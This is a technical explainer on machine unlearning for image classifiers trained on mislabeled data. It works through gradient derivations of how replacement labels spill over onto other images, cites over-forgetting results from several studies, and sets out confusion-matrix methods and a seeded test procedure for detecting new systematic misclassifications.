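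A small number of other photographs also became misclassified. These were not wide-open eyes, and the developers had not asked the model to forget anything like them, but they lay near the original boundary. Accuracy on the eyes outside the targeted group was 91%, compared with 97% for the retrained model. On the targeted eyes it was 38%, compared with 100%. (Every accuracy reported for the targeted eyes is a multiple of one eighth, so there were probably only eight of them in the test.)

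The side effects were much larger in other tests. After the model forgot one type of retinal camera, its accuracy on pictures from other cameras was 51%, compared with 71% for the retrained model. In a test on brain scans, Nahass and colleagues removed a quarter of one class, and accuracy on the remaining data was 64%, compared with 94% for retraining.

They required the forgotten images to be misclassified. They warn that if a clinic used this method when a patient asked for their data to be deleted, the model might misdiagnose that patient's future scans.

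### When the wrong label is right by accident

Most of these experiments started from correct labels, so any replacement had to be wrong. But if a model has memorized the wrong label "dog" for a photograph of a cat, the nearest other class may well be "cat", and a method meant to assign a wrong label would then assign the true one.

This is an inference rather than an experimental result. It is plausible because many of the mislabeled cats probably look somewhat like both animals, and the model has learned from thousands of correctly labeled cats. If "cat" were the nearest class for 400 of the 500 photographs, Boundary Shrink would correct those 400 labels, while random relabeling would correct about 56.

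*Machine Unlearning via Null Space Calibration* (2024) argues that replacement labels should differ from the original ones because this makes the model forget better. The paper assumes the original labels are correct, but when they are wrong, following the same rule moves the model away from the error.

In several situations, the new label would not happen to be the correct one. Some cats may be closer to another class, such as a brown cat in long grass that the model ranks as "deer" after "dog". Similar cats would then all get the same new wrong label, and the model could learn a new systematic misclassification, whereas random labels would at least have spread the errors across classes. The pixel change can also be too small to move the image out of "dog", or so large that it moves the image past "cat" into a more distant class.

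The details of how a method chooses the new class can also decide the result, though they hardly matter for correctly labeled data. Suppose a photograph of a cat is mislabeled "dog", but the model never memorized the error and gives it 75% for cat, 20% for dog and 4% for truck. Boundary Shrink moves away from the given label, "dog", so it would probably still choose "cat". A version that moved away from the model's own prediction would probably choose "dog" again. *Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting* chooses the class whose probability is closest to that of the original label. Here that is "truck", 16 points away from "dog", while "cat" is 55 points away.

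Pseudo-labeling has a problem when two classes are mislabeled as each other. If the forget set contains cats labeled "dog" and dogs labeled "cat", excluding every class that appears among its given labels rules out both correct labels. Flagging correctly labeled images by mistake can also cause errors. The nearest wrong class for a dog is probably "cat", so a batch of wrongly flagged dogs would teach the model to classify dogs as cats.

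Boundary unlearning has failed in at least one test on label noise, so developers shouldn't rely on the replacement label happening to be the correct one. They can check the replacement labels before any fine-tuning starts, but someone who looks through the photographs to do this could just as easily enter the correct labels themselves.

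## Why wrong labels on a few images change the answers for others

Fine-tuning the model to give a relabeled cat image its new label changes weights that the model also uses for every other image, so some of its other answers change as a side effect. A calculation on the last layer gives the size and direction of the change for any image, and it explains how the model can start to classify correctly labeled cats as trucks.

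### One step in the last layer

Write $\phi(x)$ for the features that the earlier layers compute from an image $x$. The last layer turns them into logits, $o_j(x) = w_j \cdot \phi(x) + b_j$ for class $j$. The gradient at each logit is still the predicted probability minus the target, and the gradient at the weights $w_j$ is that number times the features:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = \big(q_j(x) - [j = r]\big)\,\phi(x)$$

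Here $r$ is the replacement label, $q_j(x)$ is the probability that the model currently gives class $j$, and $[j = r]$ is 1 for the replacement label and 0 for every other class. Gradient descent subtracts $\eta$ times this gradient from the weights, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A second image $x'$ has its own features $\phi(x')$. Multiplying them by the change in the weights gives the change in its logits:

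$$\Delta o(x') = \eta\,\big(e_r - q(x)\big)\,\langle \phi(x), \phi(x') \rangle$$

The left side is a list with one change for each class. On the right, $e_r$ is the target, a list with 1 for the replacement label and 0 elsewhere, and $q(x)$ is the list of predicted probabilities. The difference $e_r - q(x)$ is positive only for the replacement label and most negative for whichever other class the model was most confident in. The last factor, the feature overlap, is a dot product. It multiplies each feature of $x$ by the same feature of $x'$ and adds up the results, giving a single number that is the same for all classes.

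So the step pushes $x'$ in exactly the same direction as $x$, and the overlap sets how far. If the two images have no features in common, $x'$ doesn't move. The true label of $x'$ appears nowhere in the formula, and neither does the model's current answer for it. (If training also updates the constants $b_j$, they add the same push to every image whatever its features. The example below keeps them fixed.)

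### Five relabeled cats and one clean cat

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.08 for cat, 0.90 for dog and 0.02 for truck to a mislabeled image of a cat, and the image's replacement label is "truck". With $\eta = 1$, the push $e_r - q(x)$ is −0.08 for cat, −0.90 for dog and +0.98 for truck.

A second cat has the correct label and logits of 4.0 for cat, 2.0 for dog and 0.5 for truck, so the model classifies it correctly. Its feature overlap with the mislabeled cat is 0.9, so one step changes its logits by −0.07, −0.81 and +0.88. This is not enough to change the model's answer.

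But the pushes add up. If we relabel five such cats as "truck", and each gives the same push as the first, the clean cat's scores end at about 3.6, −2.1 and 4.9. The model now calls it a truck, although neither the photograph nor its label has changed. Four relabeled cats would have been enough.

The outcome depends on which labels the five cats get. To compare scattered labels, we add the other seven classes of CIFAR-10 and assume that each starts at 0.5 on the clean cat and has almost no probability on the mislabeled cats.

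| Labels of the five cats | Cat | Dog | Truck | Highest other class | Answer for the clean cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any step | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Cat |
| All "truck" | 3.6 | −2.1 | 4.9 | 0.5 | Truck |
| All "cat" | 8.1 | −2.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Cat |
| "Truck", "deer", "frog", "ship", "airplane" | 3.6 | −2.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Cat |

The dog logit falls by the same amount whichever labels are used. When all five labels are "truck", the pushes toward "truck" add up and cause a systematic misclassification. When the five labels are all different, each wrong class gains a little, but none comes close to "cat". The probability of "cat" drops from 73% to 60%, and the lost probability spreads over several classes.

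Random labels rarely agree this much. The chance that at least four of five cats get the same wrong label is about 0.6%. If the labels were spread evenly over the nine classes other than "dog", it would take about 49 relabeled cats at these rates for another class to catch up with "cat" on the clean photograph. Scattered labels therefore mostly spread the error across classes, although enough of them can still change answers.

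Labels chosen by similarity can also concentrate in one class. If a nearest-class method relabels a group of brown cats as "deer", the model becomes more likely to classify other brown cats in grass as "deer".

Even correct replacement labels can make the model misclassify images from other classes, including real dogs. Suppose a dog image has logits of 2.0 for cat and 4.0 for dog, and an overlap of 0.5 with the five flagged cats. Relabeling all five as "cat" changes its logits to 4.3 for cat and 1.8 for dog, so the model classifies it as a cat. Such an overlap is likely because the mislabeled cats probably include many that look like dogs.

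### What the calculation leaves out

In the example, every cat got the same push. In actual training, the first "truck" label also raises the "truck" score of the other four mislabeled cats, so each later push is weaker. If the five also overlap with one another by 0.9 and the model takes one step on each in turn, the clean cat's scores end at 3.4, −0.5 and 3.5, and "truck" still wins, but by only 0.1.

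A learning rate of 1 is also far larger than developers would use. Fine-tuning reaches a similar total through many small steps, mixed with steps on other images.

The largest simplification is that only the last layer moves. Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022), in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, derived a version for the whole network:

$$q^{\text{new}}(x') - q(x') \approx \eta\,A(x')\,K(x', x)\,\big(e_r - q(x)\big)$$

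The push $e_r - q(x)$ is the same as before. The matrix $K$ replaces the feature overlap and compares how the two images' logits respond to every weight in the network. The last layer contributes the plain overlap to $K$. The matrix $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in probabilities. This formula leaves out a term that grows with the square of the learning rate, whereas the last-layer formula is exact for a step of any size. Because $K$ has an entry for each pair of classes, a push toward "truck" on one image can affect other classes on the second, so the two images are no longer guaranteed to be pushed in the same direction.

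$K$ also changes as the network learns. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, tracked its size for pairs of handwritten digits. After about 30 passes, the sizes still changed a lot, but the ranking of how strongly the digits affected one another stayed fairly stable.

Ren also took one training step on an image of a 4, with a large learning rate to make the effect visible. The probability of "4" rose for that image and for an image of a 9, but hardly changed for an image of a 0. The label was correct, so this spillover also happens in ordinary training, not only in unlearning. As training continued, the effect built up between similar digits, then faded as the network approached convergence.

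*Decoupled Distillation to Erase* used random relabeling to remove one class of CIFAR-10 without the retain set. When every layer could change, accuracy on new images of the nine other classes fell from 95.3% to 82.2%. When the last layer stayed frozen, it still fell to 85.5%. Changes to the earlier layers alone can therefore cause most of the damage. The last-layer formula is best read as the simplest case of a more general effect, not as an estimate of its size.

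### How the correctly labeled cats push back

The retain set contains thousands of correctly labeled cats, and steps on them follow the same formula with "cat" as the target. The steps are small while the model classifies these cats correctly. For example, with only three classes, at logits of 4.0, 2.0 and 0.5, the model gives "cat" a probability of 86%, so a step raises the cat logit by only 0.14 times the overlap.

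After the five "truck" labels, the model gives the same photograph 22% for cat and 78% for truck. A training step on it with its correct label raises the cat logit of another image by 0.78 times the overlap and lowers the truck logit by about as much. For another clean cat with the same probabilities and an overlap of 0.9, the step moves the cat logit from 3.6 to 4.3 and the truck logit from 4.9 to 4.2, so the model predicts cat again. The correction is larger when the wrong labels have done more damage, which is why including the retain set helps so much. Fine-tuning without the retain set has no such correction, which fits the collapse that Cha and colleagues saw after relabeling just 16 images.

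How far the correction goes depends on how many images carry each label. If the 4,500 correctly labeled cats and the 500 flagged ones all had identical features, long training would bring the model's probabilities close to the shares of the labels. If every flagged cat were relabeled "truck", the probabilities would be 90% for "cat" and 10% for "truck". With random labels, they would be about 91% for "cat" and 1% for each of the eight wrong classes in the draw. In both cases, the model would still classify an average cat correctly.

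The flagged cats are probably not average, though. Among cats with long muzzles, for example, 30 photographs might be flagged and only 20 clean. If all 30 were relabeled "truck", the model would learn to give "truck" a probability of 60%, and it would classify new cats with long muzzles as trucks. If the 30 got random labels, the model would give "cat" 47% and each of the others about 7%, so it would still answer "cat", but with much less confidence.

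In ordinary training, a network often predicts the true label of a mislabeled example before it memorizes the wrong one. Ren, Guo and Sutherland attribute this to similar examples, whose updates move the prediction toward the true label but shrink once the network has fitted them.

When unlearning starts, the model already fits the clean cat images, so their gradients are small and the new wrong labels have most of the influence. The clean images' gradients grow only once the model's predictions on them get worse. A short run of random relabeling therefore may not make the model predict "cat" for the flagged cats again, as early training does.

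### Damage close to the forget set

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked out what happens over a whole run of random relabeling instead of one step. Their model has two classes and only a last layer, and it draws fresh random labels for the forget set at every step. If training uses no weight decay (a rule that shrinks all the weights a little at each step), the total change in the logit of another image is:

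$$\Delta o(x') = \sum_{i \in F} \alpha_i\,\Delta o(x_i)$$

The sum runs over the images in the forget set $F$, and the $\alpha_i$ are the weights in the mixture of forget-set features that comes closest to the features of $x'$. If the closest mixture is half of one flagged image's features, and that image's logit falls by 4, the logit of $x'$ falls by 2. If an image's features have nothing in common with those of the forget set, its weights are zero and its logit doesn't change.

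When the run continues to convergence, the average logit of every image drifts to zero, which with two classes means a probability of 50% for each class. This is the most extreme form of diffuse error. The result depends on drawing new labels at each step, but developers usually draw them once, and a large network can then memorize them.

Adding the retain set only partly helps. Dolgova and Stich proved that, in the same simple model, long training on the full retain set brings the retained images back to the retrained model's answers, but new images don't necessarily recover. If part of a new image's features resembles the forget set and the retain set doesn't account for it, the model's logit lacks the contribution that part would make in the retrained model. So the model could do perfectly in a check on the retained cats and still give worse answers for new cats that resemble the flagged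 ones.

They also ran experiments on CIFAR-100, removing half of the "couch" images, which were correctly labeled. The table gives averages over five runs and includes a row for fine-tuning on the retain set alone, which uses no wrong labels.

| Model | All retained images | Retained couches | New couches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 99.9% | 99.7% | 49.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 94.1% | 95.2% | 58.6% |
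| Random relabeling | 94.6% | 88.2% | 50.2% |
| SalUn | 94.3% | 81.2% | 43.0% |

Across all retained images, accuracy was slightly higher after random relabeling than after fine-tuning alone, so the wrong labels don't explain the overall drop of about five points. But on the retained couch images, which had correct labels and stayed in training, accuracy was 7 points lower after random relabeling than after fine-tuning, and 14 points lower after SalUn.

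The results on new couch images fit the theory less well. Random relabeling did about as well on them as retraining, though accuracy varied by around 6 points between runs. The proofs describe training to convergence, but these runs were short and ended before forgetting was complete. The relabeled model still classified 73% of the removed couches correctly, compared with 47% for the retrained one. When Dolgova and Stich sorted images by their similarity to the forget set, the gap to the retrained model was largest for the most similar images, both retained and new.

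Longer runs of random relabeling can do much more harm to new images. He and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 pictures grouped into 20 broad classes, then randomly relabeled the sea pictures, which belong to a broad class of outdoor scenes. A network retrained without the sea pictures still assigned 84% of new sea pictures to the right broad class, because it had learned from the other outdoor scenes. After 20 passes of random relabeling, the original network assigned only 24% correctly. Accuracy on the rest of the test images was almost the same for the two networks, at 84.4% after relabeling and 84.7% after retraining, so the average did not reveal the problem.

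The replacement labels in that test were random, which could keep the new sea pictures from all being assigned to the same wrong class but did not keep them from being misclassified. The mislabeled cats should be a milder case, since He and colleagues relabeled every sea picture in the training set and left no correctly labeled ones to counteract the wrong labels.

The same pattern appears in language models. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how much a model's answers to retained questions changed after unlearning by scoring the overlap between the old and new wording. Answers changed more for examples whose internal features were closer to those of the forget set.

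### What a single label leaves open

Part of the problem lies in the replacement label itself, which names one class and gives no information about the rest. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* makes this precise by splitting the loss in two. Let $p$ be the target probabilities, $q$ the model's probabilities and $u$ the given label, here "dog". The Kullback–Leibler divergence from one to the other is:

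$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big([p_u,\,1-p_u] \,\|\, [q_u,\,1-q_u]\big)}_{\text{forgetting}} \;+\; \underbrace{(1-p_u)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, \hat q)}_{\text{retention}}$$

The forgetting term depends only on how probability is split between "dog" and all other classes combined, while the retention term depends on how the probability outside "dog" is divided among those other classes. The retention term uses $\hat p$ and $\hat q$, which are the probabilities of the other classes, rescaled to add up to 1.

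A replacement label is a one-hot target, with 1 for one class and 0 for all the others. With a one-hot target on class $r$, the loss becomes:

$$-\log(1 - q_u) \;-\; \log \hat q_r \;=\; -\log q_r$$

The model gives the mislabeled cat photograph probabilities of 0.90 for "dog", 0.08 for "cat" and 0.02 for "truck", so the forgetting term is $-\log 0.10$, or 2.30, whatever the new label. The second term is 1.61 for "truck", which has a fifth of the probability outside "dog", and 0.22 for "cat", which has four fifths. The extra loss for "truck" comes entirely from reversing the model's ranking of "cat" above "truck".

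The retention term also contains a part for each remaining class, and a one-hot target sets all of those parts to zero. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* describes these classes as lacking supervision, which is true in that the loss doesn't depend on how they share the remaining probability. If "truck" has reached 50%, the loss is 0.69 whether the other half is 40% cat and 10% deer or 10% cat and 40% deer. But the gradient at each of their logits equals the class's current probability, so training still pushes all of them down, and the most likely class hardest. For a mislabeled cat, once the probability of "dog" has fallen, the class pushed down hardest may well be "cat".

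This loss of information is one explanation for the damage to other classes when developers have no retain set. On CIFAR-100, randomly relabeling one class lowered accuracy on new images of the remaining classes from 77.8% to 67.0%. Relabeling 20 classes lowered it to 59.4%, while retraining without those classes raised it to 80.4%. The same paper proposes DELETE, which sets the target for the given label to zero and keeps the model's own proportions among the other classes.

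### Over-forgetting

*FaLW* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines an image as over-forgotten when the unlearned model gives its original label less probability than the retrained model would, by more than a small tolerance. Training on the forget set alone keeps driving this probability toward zero, because the push against the original label weakens as the probability falls but never reverses. The retrained model's probability is usually well above zero.

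Training on the retain set slows this down but doesn't reliably prevent it. Yu and colleagues found that SalUn, which also trains on the retain set, still gave forgotten images lower probabilities than the retrained model did.

He and colleagues had models forget 1% of the CIFAR-100 training images, all correctly labeled. The accuracy curves for random relabeling, SalUn and Bad Teacher passed the retrained model's level without flattening. The table compares results after 5 passes, where they had tuned the methods to match the retrained model, with results after 20 passes at the same settings.

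| Model | Forgotten 1%, after 5 passes | Forgotten 1%, after 20 passes | Test images, after 20 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 75.3% | 75.3% | 76.2% |
| Random relabeling | 75.7% | 0.0% | 76.1% |
| SalUn | 74.6% | 0.4% | 75.7% |
| Bad Teacher | 74.2% | 50.2% | 76.8% |

(The retrained model doesn't go through these passes, so its figure is the same in both columns.)

After 20 passes of random relabeling, the model misclassified all 500 forgotten images, but its test accuracy was within 0.1 points of retraining, as one would expect when a few relabeled images are spread over 100 classes and 49,500 others counteract their effect. When 10% of the images had to be forgotten, test accuracy after 20 passes was only 71.2% with random relabeling and 66.5% with SalUn, compared with 75.7% for retraining.

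Bad Teacher over-forgot less, probably because its targets are close to uniform. He et al. also measured the gap between each method's targets and the retrained model's predictions. Methods with a larger gap ended up further from the retrained model's accuracy. Their method, NatMU, blends the forgotten images with retained ones to reduce this gap, and it stayed at 71.6% after 20 passes.

For a cat image mislabeled "dog", the harm comes mainly from lowering the cat logit. Whenever the replacement label is something other than "cat", training pushes that logit down for as long as the model gives "cat" any probability. Pushing "dog" below the retrained model's level does almost no harm.

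A single stopping point may not suit the whole forget set either. Yu and colleagues built forget sets in which a few classes had many images and most had few. As the imbalance grew, SalUn forgot too little in the classes with many flagged images and too much in those with few, and the error was largest in the small classes. Labeling errors are also spread unevenly across classes. If a forget set holds 500 cats labeled "dog" and 10 trucks labeled "automobile", the number of passes that works for the cats may be too high for the trucks.

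## How to find a new systematic misclassification

A classifier can start misclassifying some cats as trucks without a visible drop in test accuracy. Each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so if 15% of the cats move to "truck", overall accuracy falls by at most 1.5 points, and unlearning may correct enough other errors to outweigh that drop. With 100 equally sized classes, the same error lowers accuracy by at most 0.15 points. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* that two networks can have almost the same weights and almost the same test error even though one misclassifies every member of a small group and the other misclassifies none.

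### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix counts the test images for each combination of true label and predicted class. Each row holds the images of one true class, and correct predictions are on the diagonal. The invented matrix below describes a model that learned from cats labeled "dog", tested on 100 new images per class. The last two rows show the cats and dogs after unlearning. Unlearning did not change the other eight rows.

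| True label | Plane | Auto | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airplane | 94 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Automobile | 0 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Bird | 2 | 0 | 90 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 3 | 70 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deer | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
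| Dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 87 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Frog | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 96 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 1 |
| Truck | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 95 |
| Cat, after unlearning | 1 | 0 | 3 | 71 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Dog, after unlearning | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 90 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

$C_{ij}$ is the number of images with true label $i$ that the model assigns to class $j$, and $n_i$ is the total number of images with true label $i$. The accuracy for class $i$ is $C_{ii}/n_i$, which is 70% for cats before unlearning.

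The two accuracies by which Goel and colleagues judge corrective unlearning also come from this matrix. With $A$ for the set of affected classes, here cats and dogs, corrected accuracy (on those classes) and retain accuracy (on the rest) are:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corr}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} C_{ii}}{\sum_{i \in A} n_i}, \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{retain}} = \frac{\sum_{i \notin A} C_{ii}}{\sum_{i \notin A} n_i}$$

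| Measure | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy | 91.1% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy on cats | 70% | 71% |
| Corrected accuracy (cats and dogs) | 78.5% | 80.5% |
| Retain accuracy (the other eight classes) | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Mistakes between cats and dogs | 29 | 11 |
| Cats called trucks | 1 | 15 |

Every measure except the last stays level or improves. Corrected accuracy doesn't change when the model calls a cat a truck instead of a dog, because both count as errors. Accuracy on trucks doesn't reveal the new error either, because it covers only real trucks.

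The truck column does show the problem. Before unlearning, the model labeled 102 images as trucks, and 95 of them (93%) were trucks. Afterward, it labeled 116 images as trucks, and still only 95 (82%) were. This percentage is the precision of the class, and it can fall even when the model recognizes real trucks as well as before.

The choice of measure also matters when developers tune an unlearning method. Goel and colleagues warn that the settings with the best overall accuracy may correct the affected classes poorly. When nobody knows the correct labels of the flagged images, they suggest averaging overall accuracy with the share of flagged images whose predicted class has changed. But a cat image whose prediction changes from "dog" to "truck" raises this score as much as one whose prediction changes to "cat". Tuning confusion-based unlearning with this score could therefore select settings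 that create new errors.

### The Interclass Confusion test

To judge a repair, experimenters need to know which labels were wrong and what the right ones were. The Interclass Confusion test, which Goel and colleagues proposed in 2022, meets this need by creating the errors on purpose:

1. Choose two classes and take the same number of training images from each.
2. Swap the labels, so that the chosen cats carry the label "dog" and the chosen dogs carry the label "cat".
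3. Train a model on the whole dataset, including the swapped images.
4. Run the unlearning method with the swapped images as the forget set.
5. Count the remaining mistakes between the two classes, once on the swapped images and once on new images.

The count on the swapped images measures memorization, and the count on new images measures how far the error has generalized. The test's main score, the targeted error, adds the mistakes in both directions:

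$$\text{targeted error} = \frac{C_{\text{cat},\text{dog}} + C_{\text{dog},\text{cat}}}{n_{\text{cat}} + n_{\text{dog}}}$$

In the invented matrix, it falls from 14.5% to 5.5%. Developers repairing cats labeled "dog" should count cats called dogs separately from dogs called cats, because only cats were mislabeled originally. If many cats are still called dogs, some of the old error remains, while a rise in dogs called cats means the repair has gone too far.

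The experimenters swapped the labels of 4,000 cat and dog images in CIFAR-10, half the cats and dogs in their training set of 40,000 images. They then fine-tuned the last 10 or 50 layers of a 110-layer network on the retain set, without assigning any replacement labels.

| Model | Swapped images still confused, of 4,000 | New cats and dogs confused, of 2,000 | Error on all test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
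| Original | 3,016 | 927 | 16.00% |
| Last 10 layers, 30 passes | 1,226 | 335 | 10.24% |
| Last 50 layers, 14 passes | 643 | 241 | 9.17% |
| Last 50 layers, 30 passes | 569 | 229 | 9.25% |
| Retrained | 390 | 184 | 9.33% |

Fine-tuning 50 layers for 14 passes gave slightly lower error across all test images than retraining did. But the fine-tuned model confused cats and dogs in 241 new images, 31% more than the retrained model's 184. Zero is the wrong target for this count, because some cats and dogs are hard to tell apart at 32 by 32 pixels and, according to the paper, the remaining labels also contain errors.

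The targeted error doesn't count cats and dogs assigned to a third class, but their number can be estimated from other figures in the paper. The original model made about 1,600 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. About 550 were on the other eight classes and 927 were between cats and dogs, which leaves about 120 cats and dogs assigned to a third class. The same subtraction gives about 240 for the retrained model, possibly because it was trained without half of the cat and dog images. Third-class errors can therefore increase without any wrong replacement labels, and only a comparison with the retrained model can separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of removing data.

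Errors were harder to remove when the classes were similar. The experimenters repeated the test with five pairs, ranked from least to most similar: frog and horse, bird and ship, airplane and deer, automobile and truck, and cat and dog. Every model, including the original and the retrained one, confused more images when the pair was more similar. A new confusion between cats and trucks might therefore be easier to remove than the old one between cats and dogs, if someone notices it.

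Errors can also be harder to find when the forget set is small. When Goel and colleagues later swapped only 500 CIFAR-10 labels, the same as the number of mislabeled cats in the running example, they saw no clear effect on new images, but the models still gave wrong answers for the swapped training images. The researchers recommend checking training images and new images separately, since an error can show up in one group but not the other.

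### Where images go when their class disappears

Removing a whole class from a network shows which wrong labels the network tends to give images of that class. Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, removed the cat class from a CIFAR-10 model. Their method finds the patterns of activity specific to cats and edits the weights to suppress them, without assigning new labels. Afterward the model labeled most cats "dog" and many of the rest as other animals. A model retrained without cats also labeled many of them "dog".

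The original model's mistakes had already pointed in this direction. It had called 8.0% of cats dogs, 3.1% birds and only 0.6% trucks.

Dogs were also the only class to lose accuracy when the cats were removed. Kodge and colleagues suggest that the method removed features the network needed to recognize dogs. When they left dogs out of the images the method was given to protect, accuracy on dogs fell by 13.7 points. Leaving out any other class lowered that class's accuracy by at most 1.7 points. Average accuracy over the nine remaining classes was still 92.4% when dogs were left out, compared with about 93.8% when another class was.

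Average accuracy was even less informative on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. After Kodge and colleagues removed the Tibetan terrier class from a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, overall accuracy fell from 80.0% to 78.9%. Accuracy on the five classes that the original model had most often confused with Tibetan terriers, such as Shih Tzu and Lhasa Apso, fell from 80.8% to 54.4%, but this accounts for only about 0.13 points of the overall drop.

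After unlearning, the class that loses the most accuracy is not always the one that receives the most images from the forgotten class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, removed the willow tree class from a CIFAR-100 model. The model then classified 25% of the willows as "palm tree", 17% as "forest" and 14% as "oak tree". But its accuracy fell most on maple trees, from 73% to 47%, and next most on lions, from 89% to 82%. The thesis attributes such losses to visual similarity, which is plausible for maples but much less so for lions. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so the drop for lions is seven images.

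In the same thesis, after a CIFAR-10 model was made to forget automobiles, it classified most of them as trucks and a few as ships, as the retrained model did. No other class lost accuracy. Classifying a forgotten automobile as a truck is therefore normal, though classifying a cat as one would be unusual.

When a model forgets a class that has no similar class, it may assign that class's images to an unrelated one. In *NOVO*, Roy, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) built a vision transformer with a separate learned key for each class, so that withdrawing a key makes the model forget the class. They tested it on the CIFAR-100 images grouped into 20 broad classes. After forgetting one of the two vehicle classes, the model labeled its images as the other about 82% of the time. It labeled forgotten aquatic mammals mostly as "fish", and forgotten people mostly as "non-insect invertebrates", because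 no similar class was left. The researchers note that a cat consistently classified as a train might raise suspicions, though they were concerned that outsiders could work out which class the model had forgotten.

Misclassification into a distant class is therefore a warning sign to check against the retrained model. If the retrained model makes the same mistake about as often, the mistake comes from the remaining data. Otherwise, the unlearning method probably caused it.

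The standard is stricter for mislabeled cats than in these experiments, because the cat class still exists and the retrained model should classify most of them as cats. It will still classify some cats as dogs, which is normal, but a jump from 0.6% to 15% in the share of cats classified as trucks would be abnormal.

### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have measured whether models assign cats mislabeled "dog" to a dissimilar class after unlearning. Santana and Cordeiro applied random relabeling to mislabeled images but reported only test accuracy and running time. Kurmanji and colleagues reported misclassifications for Bad Teacher, but not which other classes the model assigned those images to.

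The experiments on whole classes cannot fill this gap because they started from correct labels, and none of the three methods above trains a model on wrong labels. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's method favors similar classes by design, so its success in getting automobiles classified as "truck" is not evidence about random relabeling. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) adds that earlier work had largely overlooked how a retrained model classifies the forgotten images. The drift from "dog" to "truck" is therefore a prediction based on how the updates work, and its frequency in practice is unknown.

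### Why one trained model is not enough

The result of an unlearning run also depends on chance. The training seed, the number that starts the random generator for training, determines the initial weights and usually the order of the images. The unlearning seed starts the random generator for the unlearning run and, in random relabeling, can also determine the replacement labels.

Researchers often test an unlearning method by running it several times on one trained model, but it is better to use several models trained with different seeds. In *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning Using Only a Single Training Seed*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) ran each method 11 times on a single model, then once on each of 11 models trained with different seeds. The two procedures could give very different results for the same method.

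The difference was largest for selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set, and for a variant of it. Both methods are deterministic, so repeating them on one trained model always produces the same unlearned model, no matter how much the results differ between trained models.

If $Z$ is the measured result and $S$ the training seed, the total variance has two parts:

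$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[Z \mid S]\big) + \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid S)\big]$$

The uncertainty has two parts. The first is the variation between trained models, which can't be measured from one model, however many unlearning seeds are used. The second is the average variation between unlearning runs that start from the same model. Using a single training seed can also lead to an overestimate of the uncertainty, if that model happens to give unusually variable results.

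Lanyon and colleagues measured accuracy. Each cell of a confusion matrix covers far fewer images than accuracy does, so it probably varies more. Santana and Cordeiro did vary both seeds, but over only three runs.

Developers repairing one model need only that model's confusion matrix, but they need to test a method across several training seeds to judge whether it is safe to use on the next model.

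### A test procedure

Developers can test the repair on data with known labels before applying it to the real model. They can use a smaller network for the test if the full one takes a lot of compute to train.

1. Take a dataset with reliable labels and relabel 500 of its cats as "dog". Choose cats to which another model gives a fairly high probability of "dog", since real labeling errors tend to fall on such images.
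2. Train the original model with at least five training seeds. For each seed, also train a model without the 500 images.
3. Unlearn each original model with two or three unlearning seeds, using the same settings throughout.
4. Make two confusion matrices for every model, one for the new test images and one for the 500 flagged photographs, both with true labels in the rows. Split the test images into two halves first and use only one half here.
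5. Divide each row by its total, then subtract the matching retrained model's matrix. A positive number for cats called dogs means that some of the old error remains. A large positive number anywhere else off the diagonal may be a new error. Check the precision of each class as well.
6. Look at each run before averaging. Random relabeling may send cats to "truck" in one run and to "frog" in the next, and an average would make both errors look small.
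7. Test each suspected error on the second half of the test images, with the same unlearned model. If 0.6% of cats normally come out as trucks, 500 new cats should include about 3 such mistakes, and 10 or more would occur by chance only about once in 900 tests.
8. Look at the misclassified photographs and at the model's confidence. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) found that when a model had unlearned a class, it assigned images of that class to other classes with much lower confidence than it gave to correctly classified images. A hesitant "dog" for a cat fits this pattern, while a confident "truck" suggests that the model has learned a replacement label.
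9. Repeat one run with "truck" as the replacement label for all 500 cats. If the matrices don't show this deliberate error, the test set probably has too few cats that resemble the flagged ones, and a clean result in the other runs means little.
10. Then repair the real model and make the same matrices, using photographs whose true labels a person has checked. Without a retrained model, compare them with the matrices from before unlearning. The original "cat" row will contain too many dogs, but its count of trucks should be a reasonable baseline, because the labeling error never involved trucks.

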